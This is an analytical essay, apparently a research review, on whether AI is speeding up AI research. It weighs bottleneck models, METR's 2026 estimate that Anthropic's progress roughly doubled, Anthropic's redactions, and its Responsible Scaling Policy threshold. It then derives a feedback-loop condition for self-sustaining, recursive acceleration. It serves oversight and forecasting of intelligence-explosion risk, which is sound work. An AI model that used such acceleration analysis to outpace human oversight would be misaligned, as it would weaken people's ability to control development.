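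A commenter on Davidson's post gives a different argument against low values of σ. The formula treats labour and compute alike, so a low σ also implies that extra compute can't help much without extra labour. For someone whose only computer was an abacus, the formula would then predict that modern chips would speed up AI research only about fourfold. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, far more than the labour, and few people would say that most of it was wasted.

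Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't stop an acceleration early on, but could well do so after labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. The limit might matter sooner. With his equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress 32-fold at σ = 1 but only about tenfold at σ = 0.83.

### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Even if a lab can test new algorithms on its existing chips, it may not be able to use them. Some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model:

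capability = min(A, T) × T

The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Doubling A then always doubles capability. In the extreme model, better algorithms help only while A is below T.

Suppose a lab has T = 100 and A = 50, which gives a capability of 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. If automated researchers then raise A to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because the lab can't train a model large enough to benefit. Once the lab doubles its training compute, T, to 200, capability rises to 40,000. A lab in this position could greatly improve its algorithms but gain very little capability until it got more chips.

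Cunningham and colleagues counter that labs may have discovered methods that favour large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Labs had much less reason to look for methods that get the most out of a small run. If compute stopped growing, researchers could start looking for those methods, as academic labs with few chips already have to some extent. Rapid progress on fixed compute might still be possible, but past rates of progress would be a poor guide to its speed, since they come from a period when the leading labs were looking for methods that suit large runs.

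### Waiting for training runs

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each model must finish training before it can help design the next, three-month runs limit a lab to four generations a year.

Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten training runs. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a three-month run will take one month the following year, but only for a model of the same capability. On a fixed stock of chips, a lab can use an efficiency gain to train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in less time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. If training runs get shorter, each new model will therefore improve less on the last, unless research speeds up enough to compensate.

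Labs can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training. Chan and colleagues mention this option but say it is unclear how far it can go.

Individual experiments also take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The idea production function leaves this out, so it implies almost instant progress if research effort becomes large enough. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of a great researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. They describe an alternative from the economist Phil Trammell, in which research effort and the current level of algorithms are complements. A sudden large increase in the number of researchers then produces only limited progress until the algorithms have advanced, but this version is harder to estimate from data.

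### Running out of data

Labs also need training data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for models that are better than they are.

Labs have partly overcome the shortage of data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change some training code, run it and measure the result. In biology, the feedback may have to come from slow, expensive laboratory experiments. A shortage of data might therefore do little to slow progress in the skills AI research requires, while holding back the same models in other fields.

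How much data limits progress also depends on where past gains came from. If they came mostly from better data, as Millidge argues, automated researchers have to keep producing it. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text for pretraining gives a one-time boost, but that AI could help create a continuing supply of post-training data, including new practice environments. They also cite Ho and others, who argue in a 2024 study of algorithmic progress that most progress has come from getting more out of the same data. If so, better algorithms would themselves ease the data shortage.

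### Judgement about what to study

People at Anthropic are still better than Claude at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Researchers often call this "taste". If taste matters most, a lab with unlimited agents would mostly get faster answers to questions its people had already thought of.

Anthropic replies that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart. Between them, researchers make a model larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at this kind of work. Anthropic also argues that progress would compound even if Claude never developed good research taste, because people could spend most of their time setting direction while Claude did the rest.

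Under Amdahl's law, a lab that spends 5 per cent of its time setting direction could become at most 20 times as fast, even if everything else, including experiments, became instant. To reach that limit, its researchers would have to make decisions 20 times as often without making worse ones, and with less time to think about each result.

The history of the field only partly supports Anthropic's first point. Big ideas are rare, but they may account for most of the gains, as the switch to Transformers seems to have done up to 2023. A lab that automated only the incremental work might still improve quickly for years, and then have to wait for a person to have the next big idea.

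Taste could also be a skill that models acquire. Anthropic points out that models once failed at explaining jokes and later became good at it. Models also improved from one to the next on Anthropic's own test of research decisions.

### Picking the easy apples first

AI agents may run out of improvements they can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent optimising an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples. They note that several well-known researchers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, have observed that AI can contribute to frontier research by itself but picks only the low-hanging fruit.

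In the model as Tadepalli describes it, AI labour is abundant but can only pick apples up to a certain height. If a tree has 100 apples spread evenly from the ground up to five metres, robots that can reach two metres quickly pick 40 of them at almost no cost. Another thousand of the same robots wouldn't pick any more, so people have to pick the other 60. If the next robots can reach three metres, they quickly pick another 20 and then stop too.

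*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post, explains why it makes sense for a lab whose AI can do only part of the research to spend money on agents first and then on people. People remain valuable until AI can do all of the research. The post adds that many models that predict an explosion assume AI has completely automated AI research or some other activity.

METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun are consistent with this, since the agents soon stalled. But people and earlier agents had already made many of the easy improvements to that code, and a lab's newer and messier code may have many more left that agents can find. The better models could also make harder improvements than the weaker ones.

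The apple-picking model therefore predicts a burst of progress with each better AI model. Whether the bursts add up to a lasting speed-up depends on how quickly the range of discoveries that agents can make grows, compared with how quickly they exhaust the discoveries in that range.

Some improvements also have a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity. AI can at most double that code's efficiency, however capable it becomes.

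### The hardest task to automate

Economists make a more general version of these arguments. If making a product requires many different tasks, the ones that are hardest to improve eventually determine how fast the whole process improves. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) developed this idea for an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks, and Benjamin Jones (2025) applied it to research. Charles Jones (2026) discusses the idea in a review of AI's likely effects on the economy.

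Tadepalli uses the same framework for AI research. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and its labour is unlimited. The people move to the remaining tasks, and the most research they can produce is

maximum output = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − s))

L is the number of human researchers, and s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is different from σ. At s = 0, every task is equally indispensable, so automating half of them at most doubles output, and automating 90 per cent raises it at most tenfold. Amdahl's law gives the same limits for work that becomes instant. At s = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 6 times the original output with half the tasks automated and about 370 times with 90 per cent automated.

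These limits assume unlimited AI labour, so a real lab would get less. The last few tasks matter so much because going from 90 to 99 per cent automation raises the limit by another factor of 10 at s = 0, and by a factor of about 370 at s = 0.61.

Hard tasks can limit gains in algorithms as well as in people's work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts that each use half of the compute. If AI makes one part ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Progress then stalls unless AI also improves the other part.

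The main reply is that progress can keep accelerating despite a bottleneck if the bottleneck keeps shrinking fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite Davidson and co-authors, who found that rapid automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration can also sustain itself even though AI never automates every task.

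Davidson also questions whether every task is necessary. A car needs both an engine and wheels, but a lab might reach a better model through small experiments, better data or better software around an existing model. If one of these routes avoids the bottleneck, the lab can concentrate on it, so the speed of progress would depend on the easiest route. This argument is strongest for routes that need little compute, and weaker if all the routes depend on the same scarce human judgement. Chan and colleagues conclude that there are no data yet on which research tasks will remain hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

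## Testing whether a lab's progress has sped up, and whether AI is the cause

A lab's progress has sped up if its models' capabilities are rising faster than they used to. To test this, an evaluator can score the lab's models on one measure over several years and check whether the slope is steeper after a certain date than before it. Hiring, more chips, better data or a single breakthrough could also make the slope steeper, so the evaluator has to rule those out before concluding that AI caused the change.

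METR attempted both tests at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI had probably caused most of the speedup.

### Telling acceleration from a single jump

Suppose two labs have each been gaining 10 points a year on a capability index, and both start the year at 100. Lab A's pace then doubles. Lab B keeps its old pace but makes one discovery that adds 10 points to the model it finishes in the sixth month.

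| Month | Lab A (pace doubles) | Lab B (one discovery) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 105 | 102.5 |
| 6 | 110 | 115 |
| 9 | 115 | 117.5 |
| 12 | 120 | 120 |

Both labs gain 20 points in the year, twice their usual amount. A straight line fitted to lab B's five scores has a slope of 22 points a year, steeper than lab A's. The difference becomes obvious only in the following year, when lab A gains another 20 points and lab B gains 10. An evaluator who tests soon after a big jump can easily mistake the jump for a lasting acceleration.

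This problem arose in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Benjamin Todd wrote in a post that the model represented about six months of progress in just over two months on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), although outside observers believed it was on trend on Epoch AI's version. A reader replied that both claims relied on the same data from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Scores for Anthropic's later, unreleased models make that much harder to argue, and METR had access to them.

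### What METR saw

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

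Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for how much compute it used for different kinds of training, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on the scores Anthropic gave it.

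Three of those models were recent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022.

Anthropic told METR when each model became available to most of its employees, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Release dates can distort the measured rate of progress. If a lab finishes two models six months apart but holds back only the second for three months of safety tests, its progress will look a third slower than it was. Internal dates also show when a model could have begun to help with research.

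### How much faster?

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method to cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to an online reference page titled *Epoch AI*. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a model's AECI score isn't directly comparable with its public ECI score. Outsiders also can't recalculate AECI scores.

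METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had "between October 2023 and October 2025". Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

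| Analysis | Current pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with different assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The result also depends on what METR assumes about the distribution of task difficulty, because an index has no natural unit. If the hardest benchmarks are closer together in difficulty than METR assumes, recent gains will look bigger than they are, and a constant pace could look like an acceleration. Under alternative assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9,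 and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

Including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores could be the misleading ones. Which explanation is right matters because working 1.4 times as fast is well short of doubling the pace.

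METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the staff who worked on the project came to believe that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but they disagreed among themselves and remained very uncertain. They had initially thought a large acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and the need for more compute, so it is hard to dismiss the result as METR finding what it expected. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on Anthropic's productivity, had also expected a smaller speed-up, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

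### A low baseline and easily checked tasks

The size of an acceleration depends as much on the earlier pace as on the current one. Suppose a lab's index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, so the later pace is 1.9 times the earlier one. If the lab was unusually slow before October 2025 and its normal pace was 13 points a year, the later pace is only about 1.5 times normal. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

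METR avoided one source of bias by starting its baseline in March 2024. Public data show that AI progress accelerated in 2024, and a baseline from before then would have mixed that acceleration with any later effect of AI. Epoch AI found that the growth rate of the best ECI score rose by 90 per cent in April 2024, and that the growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by 40 per cent that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

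The AECI also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR limits its conclusion to these "well-specified" tasks. Models can most easily train by trial and error on such tasks, so progress on them may have sped up more than progress elsewhere. Epoch AI gave the same caveat about the acceleration of 2024. Research includes plenty of work with no known correct answer, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

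The errors could also make the speedup look smaller than it is. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently, which an average over the whole year would hide. It also found that AECI growth had sometimes understated the growth in models' practical impact.

### Ruling out other causes

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. On the public index, ten times the training compute adds about 15 points. If a lab's score rises by 14 points a year while its training compute grows fourfold a year, the lab would need another 14 points a year to double its pace. By a rough calculation, getting those points from compute alone would require training compute to grow about 34-fold a year.

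Hiring is harder to rule out as a cause. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another credited AI, saying that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. They now try far more ideas, the researcher said. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

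The timing suggests that AI was not the only cause. METR judged that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research in February 2026, four months after the break in the AECI trend. An increase in automation during 2026 can't explain an acceleration that began in 2025, although AI could already have been helping researchers a good deal without leading their work.

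METR estimates that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. This is a subjective judgement, which METR made by weighing interviews, surveys and internal data against the other explanations. Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for the conclusion. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

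The 80 per cent is a share of the acceleration, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the company's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025, so AI would be making its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

### How fast would the researchers have to be?

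Another way to test whether AI could be the cause is to estimate how much it would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers. Cotra notes that better algorithms are only one source of progress. If they accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier progress, and gains from training compute continued at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If they accounted for two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

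Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so Cotra thinks the speed-up needed after several months may be around tenfold, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

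Anthropic's employees gave a similar answer. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. Staff voted in the polls with emoji reactions, and METR considered the results very weak evidence. Greenblatt had estimated that an earlier fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff amounted to about 1.55 times across the whole company. Reducing the new figure by the same ratio, about 2.6, gives a gain of about 4.7 times, which is near the bottom of Cotra's range and less than half of the tenfold speed-up. If that is closer to the truth, AI labour alone may not have been enough to double Anthropic's pace.

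### More compute for experiments

Extra compute for research could account for the difference. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute. Researchers with too little compute can't find out which of their ideas work. METR's finding about training compute may not settle the question, because labs use most of their R&D compute on work other than the final training runs of released models.

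Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose software has to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. If R&D compute grows no faster than it used to, AI has to multiply research labour by about 5.3. If Anthropic increases its R&D compute by the same factor as labour, AI only has to multiply labour by 2.5.

Tadepalli concludes that counting this compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, and that this holds whatever the exact formula. The result follows roughly from the exponents, since labour accounts for 55 per cent of the combined effect of labour and compute, in logarithms, if both grow by the same factor. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by that share gives AI 44 per cent of the acceleration, with 36 per cent going to R&D compute and 20 per cent to everything else.

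The growth in Anthropic's experiment compute is not public, and the company's total compute costs also include serving customers. Tadepalli's argument relies on what a company in Anthropic's position would want to do, but a chip shortage could have prevented Anthropic from doing it.

Even if Tadepalli is right about the compute, AI could be indirectly responsible for it, because Anthropic might not have bought the extra chips if AI hadn't made its researchers able to use them. An estimate of how fast Anthropic would progress without AI should therefore credit part of the extra compute's effect to AI. But a government deciding what to regulate would want to know the effect of compute separately. Tadepalli thinks the result strengthens the case for rules that restrict R&D compute, since AI labour would speed up progress much less without it.

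### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the findings depended on it. METR could also publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it couldn't always describe a redaction clearly without revealing the information.

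The AECI result is only the part of the case that METR could show. The public evidence on attribution is much more limited, so readers have to take the 80 per cent largely on trust. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Access to the full data would probably not have produced agreement.

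Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would worsen the risks by giving other developers "a roadmap". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

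McCandlish's reason is sound for research methods, which a rival could copy. It is less convincing for totals such as the growth in research staff or experiment compute, which would help outsiders assess the cause without revealing what Anthropic had discovered. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it had commercial reasons to control what it disclosed. Those reasons could favor either disclosing or withholding information, because rapid progress might attract investors while evidence of greater risk might worry them.

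### Anthropic's threshold

The size and cause of the acceleration matter for Anthropic's own safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how the company manages risks from its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In the version that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two things:

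- Overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

During 2026, Anthropic came closer to saying publicly that the threshold had been reached. In its February risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic's report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR recommended that Anthropic add indicators that give earlier warning.

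Benzinga (2026) reported that in its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic now considered its research significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident in that judgement than before, because its models had begun to score too high on its most concrete tests for the results to show further improvement.

The private version of the report, which METR read, was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

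METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

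Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and that the card for Haiku 5.5 estimated it at about 1.7 times. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the registration document for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish promised a report in the following weeks on how fast Anthropic was progressing and where it stood relative to its policy.

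Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Capabilities have been improving about twice as fast, and METR thinks AI is the main reason. The policy requires only that the speed-up be plausibly attributable to AI, so the lack of public evidence for the 80 per cent is less of an obstacle to determining that the threshold has been crossed.

Both conditions are still open to doubt. METR's best estimate is almost exactly the required factor of two, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3. The policy also requires a comparison with the *fastest* sustained rate, so an unusually slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 would be the wrong baseline. The policy covers overall capabilities, while METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks. And if Tadepalli is right that compute explains much of the acceleration, it becomes harder to meet the requirement to separate AI's effect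 from that of other inputs. Anthropic has plausibly crossed the threshold, but it would also be reasonable to conclude that it is only close.

The dispute matters less for safety than the wording of the threshold suggests. A lab progressing 1.8 times as fast as before is in almost the same position as one progressing twice as fast, and METR can't measure the difference. A threshold near the middle of such a wide range is a useful warning only if the company acts before it is sure it has crossed the threshold.

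### Other labs and the public record

Public data show a clear acceleration in 2024 but much weaker evidence of another in late 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described growth in the best ECI score since September 2024 as a single rate of about 14 points a year. A lasting change at one lab may not show up in that figure, because other labs may hold the top score and the lab's best internal models may be months from release. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting an acceleration also gives too many false alarms to establish whether there was one in late 2025.

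METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI has published how long its agents run, how much inference its researchers use and how often people have to intervene, but these figures describe how its researchers work, not how quickly its models improve. Its claim to have built an automated research intern doesn't measure that speed either, because it is about the tasks a system can do. Google's models appear on the public index, but public scores don't cover its unreleased models or changes in its research staff and experiment compute.

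A similar assessment of another lab would be especially valuable because labs hired, bought chips and adopted AI agents at different times. If each lab's progress sped up soon after its researchers began relying on agents, coincidence would be a less likely explanation. A shared cause, such as a new training method, would be more likely if all the labs sped up at once regardless of how much they used AI.

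### What outsiders would need to check the claim

To check whether progress has sped up, outsiders would need a dated series of scores for released and unreleased models on benchmarks that stay the same. A lab could publish the scores some months late to protect its plans. Including private tasks that have no simple answer key, graded by people outside the lab, would also help, because there is currently little evidence about such tasks.

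Testing whether AI caused the acceleration requires data on everything else that changed. Cunningham and colleagues request staff numbers by seniority, which would show whether hiring could explain the acceleration, as one of Anthropic's researchers believed. They also want price-adjusted R&D spending, which would show how much more research the money bought.

The most useful missing data is how labs divide compute between final training runs, experiments and AI agents doing research. It would allow a direct test of Tadepalli's explanation, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues think companies could track it fairly easily. Yearly growth rates would be enough for most purposes, and would reveal less to competitors than the amounts themselves.

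If staff, experiment compute and the use of AI all grew together, even complete records would leave some doubt about which of them sped up progress. Ho and Whitfill propose assigning compute budgets at random, which would help to separate the effect of compute from that of labour. Before their teams start using a new model, managers could also record how they expect it to affect research, which would make it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterwards.

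Some evidence will remain too sensitive to publish. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see METR's full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for more information. McCandlish argues that the assessment shows why outside evaluators should have access to labs, and Anthropic has separately committed to embedding some evaluators. Giving several evaluators access to the same internal data could at least show whether METR's figure of 80 per cent reflects the evidence or one team's judgement.

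## Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up while the company was adding both staff and chips. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress would keep getting faster without those additions. In September 2026, two months before METR published its assessment, Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition for this from three quantities that labs could measure:

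return to research effort × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research effort, r, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles when effort doubles. The response of effort to capability is how much research effort rises when a lab's AI models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The response of capability to efficiency is how many points the models gain from a given increase in algorithmic efficiency.

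Multiplying the three gives the strength of one cycle of the feedback loop. If a lab doubles its algorithmic efficiency, the better algorithms produce better models, which do more research and improve the algorithms again. If the product is 0.5, this second improvement is half a doubling, the next is a quarter, and all the improvements after the first add up to one extra doubling. If the product is above 1, each improvement is larger than the last, and progress accelerates without new staff or chips.

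### The September calibration

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research effort at 1, because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. They start from the finding that ten times the training compute adds about 15 ECI points, and assume that ten times the algorithmic efficiency would do the same. That is 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency (15/2.30). The product is therefore above 1 if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

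The same threshold follows from the labs' recent history. With these values, labs tripled their research effort each year and gained about seven ECI points from better algorithms. For that pace to continue without outside help, each seven-point improvement would have to triple research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by 15 per cent.

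No study has measured how much effort each point adds, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from Anthropic's staff survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI sped up engineers, but by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9 per cent a point. The product is then 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

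This estimate is probably too high for the period it covers, because the fourfold figure is itself likely to be an overestimate and came from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The figure also covers only labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour accounts for a third of effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in labour adds only about 3 per cent to effort for each point, and the product falls to 0.19.

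But an average over 16 points may understate the value of the latest one. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

They also offer a way to estimate the response from spending, which is to multiply γ, which converts better models into extra copies of the old one, by the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, agents would need at least half of all research spending for a point to add 15 per cent. If agents take 5 per cent, a point adds only about 1 per cent. The gap between 1 and 9 per cent could mean that staff greatly overestimate their gains, or that the formula misses something important, such as a better model doing work that no number of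 older copies could do.

### How easily the verdict changes

The result is sensitive to the assumed growth of algorithmic efficiency. The recalculations in this table are simple arithmetic on published figures, not results from the paper. The rows marked "refitted" use an ECI growth rate of 14 points a year and a fourfold annual increase in training compute.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Return to research effort | Response of capability to efficiency | Effort that each ECI point must add | Is 9 per cent enough? |
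|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year, as in the paper | 1.0 | 6.5 | 15% | No |
| 10 times a year | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7% | Yes |
| 10 times a year, refitted | 2.1 | 3.8 | 12–13% | No |
| 3 times a year, refitted | 1.0 | 5.6 | 18% | No |

Ho's best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right, the same growth in effort has produced about twice as many doublings of efficiency, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, and the loop appears to be self-sustaining.

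But a tenfold improvement is inconsistent with a response of 6.5. Better algorithms would then add 15 points a year, more than the index's entire growth, before counting the extra training compute. If algorithms improve that fast, each improvement must add fewer points. Reducing the response to 3.8 brings the total to 14 points a year and raises the bar back to between 12 and 13 per cent.

The original values also predict slightly too much growth, 16 points a year instead of 14. Correcting this raises the threshold to 18 per cent. The threshold would be higher still if research effort has more than tripled each year, as it may have since labs began running large numbers of agents.

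### What METR's finding changes

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled doesn't prove that the loop is self-sustaining, because a weaker loop could produce the same result. While staff and chips keep growing, a loop with a product of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of progress, because each gain leads to further gains of half its size, then a quarter, and so on. In general, the loop multiplies the long-run pace by 1/(1 − product). METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which means AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. A product of 0.4 would be enough to produce that speedup.

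This calculation can't rule out a stronger loop, because it gives the effect after many cycles. Anthropic's acceleration was only about a year old when METR finished its work, so much of the effect may not have appeared yet, and a product above 1 could have looked much the same.

The finding weakens one objection to the September calibration, that it relied on researchers' beliefs about their own productivity. Scores for Anthropic's models provide separate evidence that research had sped up, although the case for AI as the cause still rests largely on redacted material. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises METR's view that hiring, new data or a breakthrough may have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Critics quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* point out that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing even faster than its models'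 capabilities. The faster outside inputs like compute grow, the harder it is to infer from the acceleration what AI could sustain without them.

Anthropic's more recent staff polls don't settle the matter either. Staff reported a 12-fold gain from the company's most capable internal model in October. Even taken literally, this would average 15 per cent per ECI point only if the model were no better than Opus 4.8, and it is surely better. The latest points could still be worth more than the average. The reported gain had doubled since Claude Mythos 5, which would exceed 15 per cent per point if the new model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But outsiders have no ECI score for the new model, and METR gave the polls very little weight.

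According to Infobae, METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously obstruct progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic's staff told METR that research was advancing mainly through people working with AI, not through fully autonomous work, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. If it does, each further ECI point could add more research effort than the last.

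### Spurts that run out

Even if the product were above 1 today, it might not be next year. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts".

Suppose AI can improve only one of the two parts in the earlier example, where each part uses half of the training compute. At first, making that part 1 per cent more efficient makes the whole process 0.5 per cent more efficient. Once the part is ten times as efficient, it uses only an eleventh of the compute the process still needs, so another 1 per cent improvement raises overall efficiency by just 0.09 per cent. If the loop's product started at 3 and nothing else changed, it would have fallen to about 0.55, and an acceleration that was self-sustaining at first would have ended.

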